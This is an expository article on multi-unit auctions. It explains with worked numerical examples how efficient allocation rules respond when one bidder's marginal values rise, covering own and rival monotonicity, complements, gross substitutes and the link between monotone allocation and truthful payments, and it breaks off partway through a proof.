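# Monotonicity of allocations in multi-unit auctions: how a higher value moves units between bidders

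## Identical units, marginal values and allocation rules

A multi-unit auction sells several identical items to bidders who may each want more than one. Governments sell bonds and emission permits this way. In wholesale electricity markets, the bidders are producers competing to sell, and the auction settles how much each one generates and at what price. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) treats this market as essentially a multi-unit auction of identical items. Because the units are identical, a bidder cares only about how many it gets and what it pays. If four identical units are for sale, a bidder can end up with any of five quantities, from zero to four, compared with sixteen possible bundles if the four objects are different. Bikhchandani and Mishra (2022), in *Rank-preserving Multidimensional Mechanisms*, give this smaller set of outcomes as a reason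 why identical objects are easier to study.

Monotonicity is a property of an auction's allocation rule, which determines from the bids how many units each bidder gets. Suppose one bidder comes to value the units more and bids accordingly, while everyone else bids as before. Under the most familiar allocation rule, that bidder gets at least as many units as before and each of the others gets at most as many, as one would expect. Neither result holds in every auction.

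The model goes back to the economist William Vickrey, who in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) imagined a public agency that handled every sale of a commodity. The agency would ask each buyer for a curve showing what further amounts were worth to that buyer, add the curves up, find the price at which demand met supply, and read each buyer's quantity off that buyer's own curve. Vickrey assumed that the curves slope downwards. The agency would have only the buyers' reports to go on, and buyers would have reason to understate their demand in the hope of a lower price. Later in the paper, Vickrey moved from a divisible commodity to separate units, with an issue of bonds sold by sealed bid as the example.

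### What the units are worth

Take $K$ identical units and any number of bidders. Bidder $i$ has a list of *marginal values* $v_{i1}, v_{i2}, \dots, v_{iK}$, where $v_{i1}$ is what a first unit is worth to it, $v_{i2}$ is what a second is worth once it has the first, and so on down the list. (In the textbook treatment by Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory*, this is the bidder's private value vector.) The value of $k$ units is the sum of the first $k$ entries,

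$$V_i(k) = v_{i1} + v_{i2} + \dots + v_{ik},$$

and the bidder's *utility* is this value minus its payment.

*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) gives an example with five identical spectrum licences for sale. One bidder has marginal values of 123, 113 and 103, in millions of dollars. Two licences at 75 each are worth 236 to this bidder and cost 150, which leaves a utility of 86. Units treated as identical are often only approximately so. Ausubel loosely modelled the example on the first US spectrum auction, which had ten licences of three types, and only five of them were essentially alike, with the same paired bandwidth.

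A bidder's value depends only on the units it receives, not on which rivals get the rest. Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, call this a key assumption that the notation leaves implicit. Marginal values are also never negative, because a bidder can throw away an extra unit.

Marginal values are *diminishing* when each further unit is worth no more than the one before, that is, when $v_{i1} \ge v_{i2} \ge \dots \ge v_{iK}$. Equality is allowed, so a bidder who values each additional unit at 50 has diminishing marginal values. Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, writes the same condition in terms of total values, as $V(j+1) - V(j) \le V(j) - V(j-1)$.

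*Complements* are units that are worth more together than apart, so a later entry in a bidder's list of marginal values can be larger than an earlier one. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe a bidder who would pay \$2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences but has no use for one alone. In billions, its list is (0, 2). Two rivals would each pay \$2 billion for a single licence. If the seller has two licences and awards them to the two highest marginal values, three entries tie at \$2 billion, including the first bidder's value for a second licence. If the seller picks that entry and one rival's, the first bidder gets a single licence, which is worthless to it. This cannot happen with diminishing values, because each of a bidder's units ranks at least as high as the next. The seller can then go down the ranking until the units run out.

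### What the seller does with the reports

The seller cannot see the bidders' values, so each bidder submits a report, a list of marginal values that may differ from the true ones. An *allocation rule* is a function that takes all the reports and returns the number of units each bidder gets, with a total of at most $K$. A *payment rule* takes the same reports and returns what each bidder pays.

An allocation rule can be almost any function of the reports. The seller could hold units back, ignore the reports, or sell all $K$ units as a single lot to whoever reports the highest total. The most familiar rule gives each bidder one unit for each of their reported marginal values that is among the $K$ highest. If the reports are true and marginal values diminish, this rule is *efficient*, meaning that no other division of the units has a higher total value. Any other division leaves out at least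 one of the $K$ highest marginal values and at best replaces it with one that is no higher.

An allocation rule needs a convention for ties. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) uses a rule that gives a bidder a unit only if its bid strictly exceeds the rival bid it would displace, so some units can go unsold when bids are equal. A seller could also break ties by drawing lots.

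An allocation rule and a payment rule are together *truthful* if reporting one's true values is a best choice whatever the others report. (Economists also say "strategy-proof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".) Write $x_i$ for the number of units bidder $i$ gets, $p_i$ for its payment and $v_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports. Then for every bidder $i$, every true list $v_i$, every other list $v_i'$ it might send in, and every $v_{-i}$,

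$$V_i\big(x_i(v_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; V_i\big(x_i(v_i', v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}).$$

The left side is the bidder's utility from an honest report, and the right side is its utility from a false one. The same true value function $V_i$ appears on both sides because a false report can change how many units the bidder gets and what it pays, but not what those units are worth to it. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible set of rival reports, including ones that no sensible rival would send. In return, bidders don't need to guess what the others will do, and Vickrey counted the saving in time and market research among the main advantages of such a sale.

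### Four units and three bidders

Suppose there are four units for sale, and three bidders with these marginal values:

| Bidder | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Fourth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 65 | 30 | 10 |
| Bo | 90 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Cy | 80 | 50 | 25 | 15 |

All three lists are diminishing, and no two of the twelve values are equal, so there are no ties. The four highest values are Ann's 100, Bo's 90, Cy's 80 and Ann's 65, so Ann gets two units, Bo one and Cy one, for a total value of 335. The next-best division gives Ann's second unit to Bo, who values it at 60 instead of 65, for a total of 330. If the units were sold as one lot, Bo would win all four, because Bo has the highest total value for them (210, against 205 for Ann and 170 for Cy). That is 125 less than the total when the units are sold separately.

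The seller can also reach the same division by posting a price per unit and letting everyone buy as many as they like, which is closer to Vickrey's agency. At a price of 62, Ann wants two units and Bo and Cy want one each, for a total of four. At 55, Bo would want a second unit, bringing the total to five. At 70, Ann would give up her second unit, leaving one unsold. Any price strictly between 60 and 65 clears the market, and the bids above it are exactly the four highest. Ausubel and Milgrom treat the two descriptions as equivalent when the units are discrete.

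The highest-values rule does not specify what bidders pay, and whether they have reason to report their values honestly depends on the payments. Suppose each winner paid its own bids for the units it won. If everyone were honest, Ann would pay 165 for two units worth 165 to her, so her utility would be zero. If she instead reported 61 for each of her first two units and nothing for the rest, the ranking would be 90, 80, 61, 61, 60, and she would still win two. She would pay 122, and her utility would be 43. The highest-values rule is therefore not truthful with this payment rule, although a different payment rule does make it truthful.

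### Two claims about a higher value

There are two things one might want to say about a bidder whose values go up while the rivals' reports stay fixed.

*Own monotonicity*: if a bidder's marginal values all rise or stay the same, that bidder never gets fewer units.

*Rival monotonicity*: if a bidder's marginal values all rise or stay the same, no other bidder gets more units.

These names are plain descriptions and not standard terms. In symbols, let $v_i' \ge v_i$ mean that every entry of the new list is at least as large as the matching entry of the old one. Own monotonicity is then the inequality

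$$x_i(v_i', v_{-i}) \ge x_i(v_i, v_{-i}),$$

and rival monotonicity is

$$x_j(v_i', v_{-i}) \le x_j(v_i, v_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } j \ne i.$$

Own monotonicity concerns only the units of the bidder whose values rose, and rival monotonicity only those of everyone else. Payments appear in neither.

For instance, suppose Ann's values rise from (100, 65, 30, 10) to (100, 70, 45, 10). Own monotonicity requires that she still get at least two units, and rival monotonicity requires that Bo and Cy each get at most one. With diminishing values, the rule that gives units to the four highest values satisfies both, because raising a value never lowers its rank among rivals' values.

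If the seller always sells every unit, any units Ann gains must come from the other bidders in total, but rival monotonicity is about each of them separately. Own monotonicity therefore doesn't imply rival monotonicity. For example, when Ann's values rise, her own count could stay at two while a unit passes from Bo to Cy, which violates only rival monotonicity. The reverse implication does hold when every unit always sells. If no rival gains when Ann's values rise, the rivals' total cannot go up, so Ann's count cannot go down. With only two bidders and no unsold units, the claims are equivalent, since one bidder's count is always $K$ minus the other's. If the seller may keep units back, rival monotonicity no longer implies own monotonicity, because a rule could take a unit from Ann when her values rise and leave it unsold, giving nothing to Bo or Cy.

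### One private number or several

Ann's report has four numbers in it. In some auctions one number per bidder is enough. Vickrey's tractable cases were of this kind: each buyer wants at most one unit, or more generally each wants a specified quantity or nothing. Suppose everyone knows that Ann needs exactly two units and that a single one is useless to her. All she can report is what the pair is worth, say 165. The literature calls such a setting *single-parameter*, and calls a bidder like this *single-minded*. (Her list of marginal values would be (0, 165, 0, 0), so a bidder with one private number can perfectly well have complements.)

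If the seller does not know the quantity Ann needs, she has to report it along with her value, and she can lie about either. This can make a large difference when honesty has to be *obviously* best, meaning that the worst outcome after an honest move is at least as good as the best outcome after a deviation. When the quantities are known, there are auctions of this type whose total value falls short of the optimum by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of units or bidders. When the quantities are private, Ron proves that no deterministic auction of this type can guarantee a factor better than the number of units or the number of bidders, whichever is smaller, provided that bidders never lose by taking part and never receive money. An ascending auction of all the units as one lot already achieves that factor.

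Reports can be even longer. In *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2014) study bidders who submit up to $k$ different quantities with a price for each. A full list of marginal values, like Ann's, has one number for each unit.

The theory differs because many pairs of reports cannot be ranked when a bidder has several private numbers. With only one, every change of report is either a rise or a fall, so own monotonicity covers them all, and a monotonicity condition is enough to tell which allocation rules some payment rule can make truthful. For example, with several values, if Ann reports (120, 55, 30, 10) instead of (100, 65, 30, 10), she raises her first value and lowers her second. Neither list is higher than the other, so own monotonicity does not apply, but a truthful auction must still ensure that she gains nothing by reporting whichever list is false.

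## How the efficient allocation responds when one bidder's values rise

Suppose Ann's marginal values rise from (100, 65, 30, 10) to (120, 95, 85, 30), while Bo's stay at (90, 60, 40, 20) and Cy's at (80, 50, 25, 15). The four highest values are now Ann's 120, 95 and 85 and Bo's 90, so Ann goes from two units to three, Cy drops from one to none, and Bo keeps one. The total value rises from 335 to 390.

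Own monotonicity and rival monotonicity both hold here under the efficient rule, but for different reasons. Ties aside, a seller who maximises total value never takes units from a bidder whose marginal values rose, even if some bidders have complements. Rival monotonicity, however, can fail when one of the rivals has complements.

### The rival bids Ann has to beat

Take Ann out of the auction for a moment. The four units then go to the four highest bids from Bo and Cy, which are 90, 80, 60 and 50. To give Ann one unit, the seller has to turn down one of these bids, and turning down the 50 costs the least. A second unit for Ann costs the 60, a third costs the 80 and a fourth costs the 90. So Ann's successive units have to beat 50, 60, 80 and 90. (The bids she displaces are also what she would pay in Vickrey's auction.)

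The bidder's old values for her first three units are 100, 65 and 30, and the competing bids she has to beat are 50, 60 and 80, so she wins two units. Her new values for those units are 120, 95 and 85, so she wins all three. She doesn't win a fourth, because she values it at 30 and would have to beat a bid of 90. Her values fall from unit to unit while the bids she has to beat rise, so if she fails to win one unit, she can't win a later one.

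In general, let $r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_K$ be the $K$ highest bids from everyone except bidder $i$. With diminishing values and no ties, bidder $i$ wins a $k$-th unit exactly when

$$v_{ik} > r_{K-k+1}.$$

Starting from her old list, Ann keeps exactly two units as long as her second value stays above 60 and her third stays below 80. So raising her first value from 100 to a million would not get her another unit.

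In the ascending auction that Ausubel proposed, the same numbers appear one at a time as the price rises. In his example with five licences, the bidder with values of 123, 113 and 103 has four rivals, whose five highest bids are 125, 125, 85, 75 and 65. When the price reaches 65, the rivals together want only four licences, so this bidder has "clinched" one. It clinches a second at 75, when the rivals want three, and a third at 85, when they want two. These prices are the lowest three of the five rival bids.

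### Why Ann never loses units

Comparing bids one by one works only when marginal values diminish. A proof that works for any values starts from the total value that the seller maximises. Let $V(k)$ be Ann's value for $k$ units, and let $W(m)$ be the highest total value her rivals can get from $m$ units. If Ann gets $k$ of the $K$ units, the highest possible total is $V(k) + W(K-k)$, so an efficient seller chooses the $k$ that maximises this sum.

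| Ann's units | Rivals' best value from the rest | Total with Ann's old values | Total with Ann's new values | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| 1 | 230 | 330 | 350 | 20 |
| 2 | 170 | 335 | 385 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 285 | 390 | 105 |
| 4 | 0 | 205 | 330 | 125 |

The increase in the last column is the sum of the rises in Ann's first $k$ marginal values, so it never shrinks as $k$ grows. Adding it to the old totals can therefore only move the best choice towards more units for Ann.

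To prove this in general, let $k$ be Ann's number of units under her old value function $V$, and $k'$ her number under the new function $V'$. Each choice was optimal when the seller made it, so

$$V(k) + W(K-k) \;\ge\; V(k') + W(K-k'),$$

$$V'(k') + W(K-k') \;\ge\; V'(k) + W(K-k).$$

Add the two inequalities. The rivals' terms cancel, and what remains is

$$V'(k') - V(k') \;\ge\; V'(k) - V(k).$$

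The left side is the rise in Ann's value for $k'$ units, and the right side is the rise in her value for $k$ units. If she has lost units, then $k' < k$, and the right side equals the left side plus the rises for units $k'+1$ to $k$, none of which is negative. The inequality can hold only if those extra rises are all zero, in which case both of the original inequalities are equalities. Ann can therefore lose units only if her values for those units didn't change and the two outcomes tied in total value under both reports.

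Nothing in this argument uses diminishing values. $W$ can be any function whatsoever, so the rivals may have complements, and so may Ann.

Results showing that an optimal choice moves in one direction as a parameter rises are called *monotone comparative statics*. *Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems* (Galichon, Samuelson and Vernet, 2022) proves a general version of the step with the two inequalities, using a condition from Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon called *single crossing*. Under this condition, if a larger choice is at least as good as a smaller one when the parameter is low, and no better when the parameter is high, then the two choices must tie in both cases. In the auction, the parameter is Ann's list of marginal values and the choice is her number of units. The paper also proves the converse, that if an objective lacks single crossing, the optimal choice can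 move the wrong way for some set of options.

### What has to rise

Own monotonicity concerns marginal values, so a rise in a bidder's total values is not enough to guarantee it. Suppose a bidder's marginal values for two units change from (70, 65) to (90, 50). The value of one unit rises from 70 to 90 and the total value of two units rises from 135 to 140, but the marginal value of the second unit falls from 65 to 50.

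Suppose the two highest rival bids are 60 and 50. The bidder then faces *unit prices*, which depend only on the rivals' reports, of 50 for a first unit and 60 for a second. With the old values, it gains 20 from one unit and 25 from two, so it takes two. With the new values, it gains 40 from one unit and 30 from two, so it takes one, and the other unit goes to the rival who bid 60. The bidder loses a unit even though its total value rose both for one unit and for two.

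This example doesn't contradict the proof, because the marginal value of the second unit fell from 65 to 50. The rise in total value, $V'(k) - V(k)$, shrinks from 20 at one unit to 5 at two. It could not have shrunk if every marginal value had risen. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen (2003), in *Incentive Compatibility in Multi-unit Auctions*, likewise state their condition for truthful auctions in terms of marginal utilities, not totals.

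When the goods differ, a buyer may give up a good even though its value for each good has risen. *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan, 2021) gives an example from earlier work by Hart and Philip Reny. A seller charges 1 for the first good, 2 for the second and 4 for both. A buyer that values the goods at 1 and 2.3 buys the second and gains 0.3. If the values rise to 2 and 2.7, the buyer can gain 1 from the first good but only 0.7 from the second, so it switches to the first and pays 1 instead of 2.

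Ben Moshe and colleagues work out when this can't happen, for a single buyer whose value for a set of goods is the sum of the individual goods' values and a seller who doesn't use lotteries. With suitable tie-breaking, the buyer never loses a good when their values rise exactly when the prices are *submodular*, which means that adding a good to the purchase costs no more if the buyer is already taking others. Ann's prices of 50, 60, 80 and 90 rise with each unit, which is the opposite pattern, yet she never loses a unit when her marginal values rise. This is because her units are identical, so she can only choose how many to take and has no other good to switch to.

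### Ties

The proof leaves a gap when values tie. Suppose Ann's second value is 60, the same as Bo's. The fourth unit can then go to either of them for a total of 330. A seller could give it to Ann when she reports (100, 60, 30, 10) and to Bo when she reports (110, 60, 30, 10). Both decisions are efficient, but Ann has raised a value and lost a unit to Bo.

The seller can avoid this problem by settling ties in a fixed order, for instance by always ranking Ann's bid above an equal bid from Bo, and Bo's above an equal bid from Cy. With complements, the seller can list all possible divisions in advance and always choose the first one that reaches the highest total. Ann can lose units after a rise only if her old and new divisions tie under both reports, and a fixed list would pick the same division both times. A lottery also works if the seller draws the order once, before seeing any bids. If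 the seller draws again after each report, Ann can win the tie with the lower report and lose it with the higher one.

Another way to deal with ties is to compare whole sets of optimal quantities. When Ann reports (100, 60, 30, 10), for example, it is optimal to give her either 1 or 2 units. Galichon and colleagues compare such sets with the *strong set order*. The set has risen in this order if, for any number that was optimal before the rise and any number that is optimal after it, the smaller of the two was optimal before and the larger is optimal after. Own monotonicity holds in this sense for every efficient seller, without any rule for ties.

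### Why no rival gains

An efficient seller must divide the units Ann doesn't get efficiently among the other bidders, since otherwise it could redivide them and raise the total value. Ann's report therefore affects what Bo and Cy get only through the number of units she leaves. If ties are settled in a fixed order, a unit can't pass from Bo to Cy while Ann keeps two units. Muto and Shirata (2013), in *Goods Revenue Monotonicity in Combinatorial Auctions*, use the same fact for a good that the seller can split into any fractions, where each rival gets what it would get if the seller offered the remaining quantity to the rivals alone.

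Own monotonicity already implies that Ann leaves her rivals no more units than before. It remains to show that no rival gets more when the rivals have fewer units to share, and this step requires diminishing values. The rivals' bids, from highest to lowest, are Bo's 90, Cy's 80, Bo's 60 and Cy's 50. If Ann leaves four units, all four bids win. Each time she takes another unit, the lowest winning rival bid drops out and no new one comes in. Cy's 50 drops out first, then Bo's 60, Cy's 80 and Bo's 90.

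In symbols, let $n_j(m)$ be the number of rival $j$'s bids among the $m$ highest rival bids. Making $m$ smaller can only remove bids from this group, so $n_j$ never rises as $m$ falls. If Ann goes from $k$ units to $k' \ge k$, then

$$x_j' = n_j(K-k') \;\le\; n_j(K-k) = x_j \quad \text{for every rival } j,$$

which is rival monotonicity. In the example, Ann's third unit comes out of Cy's allocation because Cy's 80 was the lowest accepted rival bid. Bo would lose his remaining unit only if Ann's fourth value passed 90.

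This argument requires the rivals' values to diminish, but not Ann's. Suppose only a pair of units is of any use to her. She wins the pair when she values it at more than 110, the sum of the two lowest of the rivals' four highest bids. If her value for the pair rises from 100 to 165, she wins it, and Bo and Cy each go from two units to one.

When everyone's values diminish, one can also follow the change through the bids that each person has to beat.

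| Bidder | Bids to beat before the rise | Units | Bids to beat after the rise | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50, 60, 80, 90 | 2 | 50, 60, 80, 90 | 3 |
| Bo | 50, 65, 80, 100 | 1 | 80, 85, 95, 120 | 1 |
| Cy | 60, 65, 90, 100 | 1 | 85, 90, 95, 120 | 0 |

Ann's row stays the same because it contains only her rivals' bids. Every number in the other two rows is higher. Bo's first value of 90 still exceeds the lowest bid he has to beat, but by 10 instead of 40. Cy's 80 was enough to beat the earlier bid of 60, but it is below the new one of 85.

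The two properties also combine. Suppose Ann's marginal values rise while Bo's and Cy's fall. Ann can't lose units because of her own rise. By rival monotonicity, she can't gain units when a rival's values rise, so she can't lose any when Bo's or Cy's values fall. *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods* (2020) treats the combined property as a condition that an auction might have to meet. Under this condition, a bidder wins at least as many units when its own demand rises and its rivals' reported demands fall.

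### Prices, and how the loss splits when units are divisible

The same change may be more familiar in terms of a market price. A price of 62 cleared the market before Ann's values rose. At that price she now wants three units instead of two, which brings total demand to five. The price has to rise until someone gives up a unit, and the new clearing prices lie between 80 and 85. Bo and Cy face a higher price with the same values, so neither wants more units than before.

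Similar results hold for clearing prices when there are several types of good. *A flow-based ascending auction to compute buyer-optimal Walrasian prices* (2023) covers buyers who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, up to a limit on how many items they want. If some of these limits rise, or the supply of some goods falls, the lowest clearing prices never go down. *Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* (2023) proves this for a wider class of buyers, and for both the lowest and the highest clearing prices. It also gives an example in which other changes in the buyers' valuations do not move prices in the expected direction. This cannot happen when there is a single type of good and Ann's marginal values rise, because she then wants at least as many units as before at every price.

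If the good is divisible, like electricity or Vickrey's commodity, we can calculate how much each rival loses. In Muto and Shirata's setting, each bidder's marginal value falls smoothly as its quantity grows, and is high enough near zero that every bidder gets some of the good. An efficient division then gives all bidders the same marginal value, because otherwise moving a little of the good from a bidder with a lower marginal value to one with a higher marginal value would raise the total value. This common marginal value acts as a price, and each bidder gets the quantity it would demand at that price.

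Let $s_j$ be the slope of bidder $j$'s demand, meaning the quantity by which its demand falls when the price rises by one. Suppose Ann's demand goes up by $d$ at every price, while the supply stays fixed. If the price rises by $\Delta$, all bidders together, Ann included, cut their demand by $\Delta$ times the sum of their slopes. For the market to clear again, this cut has to offset the extra $d$, so

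$$\Delta = \frac{d}{\sum_l s_l}.$$

Rival $j$ then loses

$$s_j \Delta = d \cdot \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l},$$

and Ann's gain is $d$ minus her own cut, $d \cdot s_{\text{Ann}} / \sum_l s_l$. Suppose the slopes are 1 for Ann, 2 for Bo and 3 for Cy, and Ann's demand rises by 12. The price goes up by 2. Bo loses 4, Cy loses 6, and Ann ends up with 10 more, because the higher price has put her off the other 2.

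Every rival with a positive slope loses part of its allocation. The rival whose demand responds most to the price, meaning its marginal value changes least with quantity, loses the most. When units can't be divided, losses come in whole units, and in the main example Cy bore the entire loss. The formula is exact for straight-line demand curves and approximate for small shifts in curved ones. Once a rival has no units left to give up, its slope is no longer included in the sum.

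If Ann's marginal value rises by $h$ at every quantity, her demand at each price rises by $d = s_{\text{Ann}} h$, and Bo loses $h \, s_{\text{Ann}} s_{\text{Bo}} / \sum_l s_l$ units. This expression is symmetric in Ann and Bo, so an equal rise in Bo's marginal values would reduce Ann's allocation by the same amount.

### Gross substitutes

Economists usually define the condition behind such results, *gross substitutes*, by how a bidder reacts to prices. Raising the prices of some items must never make the bidder give up an item whose price stayed the same. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced the condition in 1982. *Gross Substitutes Condition and Discrete Concavity for Multi-Unit Valuations* (Shioura and Tamura, 2015) surveys later versions for goods that come in several units.

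The gross substitutes condition places no restriction on values when identical units share one price, because no unit keeps its old price when the price changes. Milgrom and Strulovici (2008), in *Substitute Goods, Auctions, and Equilibrium*, therefore let every unit have its own price. They call the resulting condition *strong substitutes* and show that for a single good it implies diminishing marginal values. The converse also holds, because Shioura and Tamura show that gross substitutes includes values that depend only on the number of items and have diminishing increments. Gross substitutes and diminishing marginal values are therefore equivalent for identical units when each has its own price.

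Milgrom and Strulovici give an example in which a bidder with increasing marginal values drops two units when the price of one rises. One unit is worth 1 to the bidder and two are worth 3, so the marginal values are (1, 2). At a price of 1.4 for each unit, the bidder buys both and gains 0.2. If the price of one rises to 1.7, the pair costs 3.1 and the bidder buys nothing, giving up even the unit that still costs 1.4. With diminishing marginal values, a bidder priced out of one unit would keep the other if it was worth buying before. Rival monotonicity depends on bidders keeping their other units in this way, because a bidder who drops several units when it loses one leaves some for another bidder.

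Diminishing values are no longer enough once a second type of good is for sale. In another example from Milgrom and Strulovici, a firm can use one unit of an input X, or up to two units of an input Y. Any one unit produces output worth 1, two units of Y produce about 1.41, and X adds nothing if the firm already has some Y. The marginal value of Y therefore diminishes from 1 to 0.41. If X costs 0.2 and the two units of Y cost 0.3 and 0.2, the firm buys both units of Y and gains 0.91. If the price of the second unit of Y rises to 0.7, the firm does best by buying only X, for a gain of 0.8. It drops the first unit of Y even though that unit still costs 0.3. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* notes that *submodularity*, the counterpart of diminishing values for goods that differ, is in general weaker than gross substitutes.

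### When a rival has complements

Two units are for sale. Bidder A wants both or nothing and would pay 10 for the pair. Bidders B and C each want one unit, which B values at 6 and C values at 3. Giving both units to A is worth 10, and giving one each to B and C is worth 9, so A gets both.

Now raise B's value to 8. B and C together are worth 11, and each of them gets a unit. C had no units before and has one now, with exactly the same bid of 3. B's own monotonicity is intact, since B went from zero units to one, but rival monotonicity has failed. The switch comes when B's value passes 7, which is the amount C's bid leaves to make up against A's 10. (With Vickrey's payments, a further rise in B's value can also lower the seller's revenue.)

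B's report still affects A and C only through the number of units B leaves them. But A and C no longer divide those units in the way the earlier proof needs, because C gets more when fewer are left. If B leaves two units, both go to A, but if B leaves only one, it is useless to A and goes to C.

A buys two units at any price below 5 and none at any price above 5, and never wants exactly one. Below 5, A and B together want at least three units, and above 5 only B might want any. At 5, A is indifferent between two units and none, so total demand is either three or one. No price clears the market, whether B's value is 6 or 8, so the argument that a higher price makes every rival buy less doesn't apply. The seller also can't find the efficient division by searching for a price, as it can with diminishing values. Dobzinski and Nisan point out that finding this division is in general essentially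 a knapsack problem, the standard hard problem of packing items of different sizes and values into limited space.

Muto and Shirata describe a related condition, from earlier work by Ausubel and Milgrom, that a bidder adds no more to the highest total value when it joins a larger group of bidders than when it joins a smaller one. This condition holds when goods are substitutes for everyone, but it fails here. C adds nothing to A alone, since the highest total is 10 with or without C. Once B has a value of 8, C raises the highest total from 10 to 11. B and C can outbid A only together, so they are in effect complements, although neither has any complementarity in its own values.

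A's values in this example are extreme, and milder complements are sometimes harmless. Let A's marginal values be $(a, 10-a)$ with $a$ below 5, and let C value its one unit at $c$. If A and C share two units, A takes both when its second unit is worth more to it than the unit is to C, that is, when $c < 10 - a$. If they share one unit, C takes it when $c > a$. So C gains from B's arrival exactly when

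$$a < c < 10 - a,$$

meaning that C's value lies between A's first marginal value and its second. For instance, if A's values are (4, 6) and C's value is 3, B takes a unit from A and C still gets nothing. With diminishing values, A's second value is no higher than its first, and there is no room for C in between.

The same failure can occur with any bidder who values some unit more than the one before it, however many units are for sale. Suppose C makes a single bid between those two values, other bidders take any surplus units with very high bids, and B's value for one unit rises from zero to something very high. B then takes a unit from the bidder with complements, who loses another one to C. A seller who doesn't know who will bid can therefore be sure of rival monotonicity only if every bidder's marginal values diminish.

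Weaker conditions are enough for some groups of bidders. If the only bidder with complements is the one whose values rise, no rival gains units, because the earlier proof relied only on the rivals' values. In the example, raising A's value can take units away from B and C but can't give them any. Rival monotonicity also holds if every bidder has marginal values that never fall from one unit to the next. Giving all the units to one bidder is then always efficient, and when a bidder's values rise, either the winner stays the same or that bidder wins every unit. Rival monotonicity can fail when bidders with complements compete with bidders without them. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2024), in *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, trace the lack of clearing prices to a similar conflict, in which two goods are complements for one person and substitutes for another. In their example,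 one buyer would pay \$1 for an apple and a banana together, a second would pay \$1 for either fruit, and no prices can sell exactly one of each.

Even without diminishing values, if some price clears the market before one bidder's values rise and some price clears it afterwards, no rival gains units except through a tie at an unchanged price. If the second price is higher, every rival wants at most as many units as before, because a bidder never buys more identical units at a higher price, even if the units are complements. If the second price is lower, every rival wants at least as many, but by own monotonicity the rivals together can't have more units than before, so none of their allocations changes. If the price is the same, only a tie can move a unit from one rival to another. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym find that requiring units of the same good to be substitutes is essentially necessary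 for guaranteeing that clearing prices exist, which suggests how widely this condition applies.

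## Why monotone allocation makes truthful bidding possible

When Ann paid her own bids for the units she won, she gained by understating her values. Changing the payment rule can remove that incentive, but only for some allocation rules. If a bidder's private information is a single number, payments that make honesty the bidder's best choice exist exactly when the bidder's allocation never falls as its report rises, a property called own monotonicity.

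### One private number

Suppose everyone knows that Ann's marginal values are always in the proportions 1, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.1, but only Ann knows their scale, $t$. Her list of values is then $t$ times (1, 0.65, 0.3, 0.1). Her true $t$ is 100, which gives the familiar (100, 65, 30, 10), but she can report any number.

Ann's value for the units she gets is $qt$, where $q$ is 0, 1, 1.65, 1.95 or 2.05 for zero, one, two, three or four units. More units mean a larger $q$, so own monotonicity holds for Ann exactly when $q$ never falls as her report rises. For a bidder who values every unit equally, $q$ is the number of units she gets. For a bidder who wants a fixed quantity or nothing, $q$ is 1 if she gets that quantity and 0 if she doesn't.

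Under the efficient rule, Ann's successive units have to beat rival bids of 50, 60, 80 and 90. She wins a first unit once her report passes 50, and a second once 0.65 times her report passes 60, which happens at about 92.3. She wins a third at about 266.7 and a fourth at 900. As her report rises, $q$ increases in steps and never falls.

### The theorem and its proof

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved the theorem for the sale of a single object. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, proved a version for any quantity, in which honesty is best whatever the others report. Hold the rivals' reports fixed, and let $q(t)$ and $p(t)$ be what a bidder gets and pays when it reports $t$. An honest bidder's utility is $U(t) = t\,q(t) - p(t)$. Payments that make honesty best for every $t$ exist if and only if $q(t)$ never falls as $t$ rises, and they must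 then have the form

$$p(t) = p(0) + t\,q(t) - \int_0^t q(s)\,ds.$$

The constant $p(0)$ may depend on the rivals' reports but not on the bidder's own. Sellers usually set it to zero. A bidder who values the units at zero then pays nothing, and no bidder who reports truthfully loses by taking part.

To see why $q$ can't fall, take a bidder who values every unit equally, and a rule that gives it two units if it reports 60 but only one if it reports 80. Let $d$ be the extra charge for getting two units instead of one. A bidder whose true value is 60 will report it truthfully only if $d$ is at most 60, and a bidder whose true value is 80 will do so only if $d$ is at least 80. No charge meets both conditions, so this rule can't make truthful bidding optimal at both values.

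The general proof uses the same pair of temptations. Let $t > s$. If a bidder with value $t$ reports $s$, it gets the same deal as an honest bidder with value $s$, except that what it gets is worth $(t-s)\,q(s)$ more to it. Honesty therefore requires $U(t) \ge U(s) + (t-s)\,q(s)$. A bidder with value $s$ who reports $t$ gets $U(t) - (t-s)\,q(t)$, which must not exceed $U(s)$. Together,

$$(t-s)\,q(s) \;\le\; U(t) - U(s) \;\le\; (t-s)\,q(t).$$

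Comparing the two ends gives $q(s) \le q(t)$, so a truthful rule must be monotone.

These inequalities also determine the payments. If we divide the range from 0 to $t$ into equal steps, utility rises over each step by at least the step length times $q$ at the lower end, and by at most the step length times $q$ at the upper end. The two bounds on the total rise differ by the step length times $(q(t) - q(0))$, which goes to zero as the steps shrink. Both bounds therefore converge to the area under $q$, so $U(t) = U(0) + \int_0^t q(s)\,ds$. Substituting this into $p(t) = t\,q(t) - U(t)$ gives the payment formula.

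For the converse, let $q$ be monotone and let the payments follow the formula. A bidder with value $t$ who reports $s$ instead gives up

$$U(t) - U(s) - (t-s)\,q(s) = \int_s^t \big[q(r) - q(s)\big]\,dr.$$

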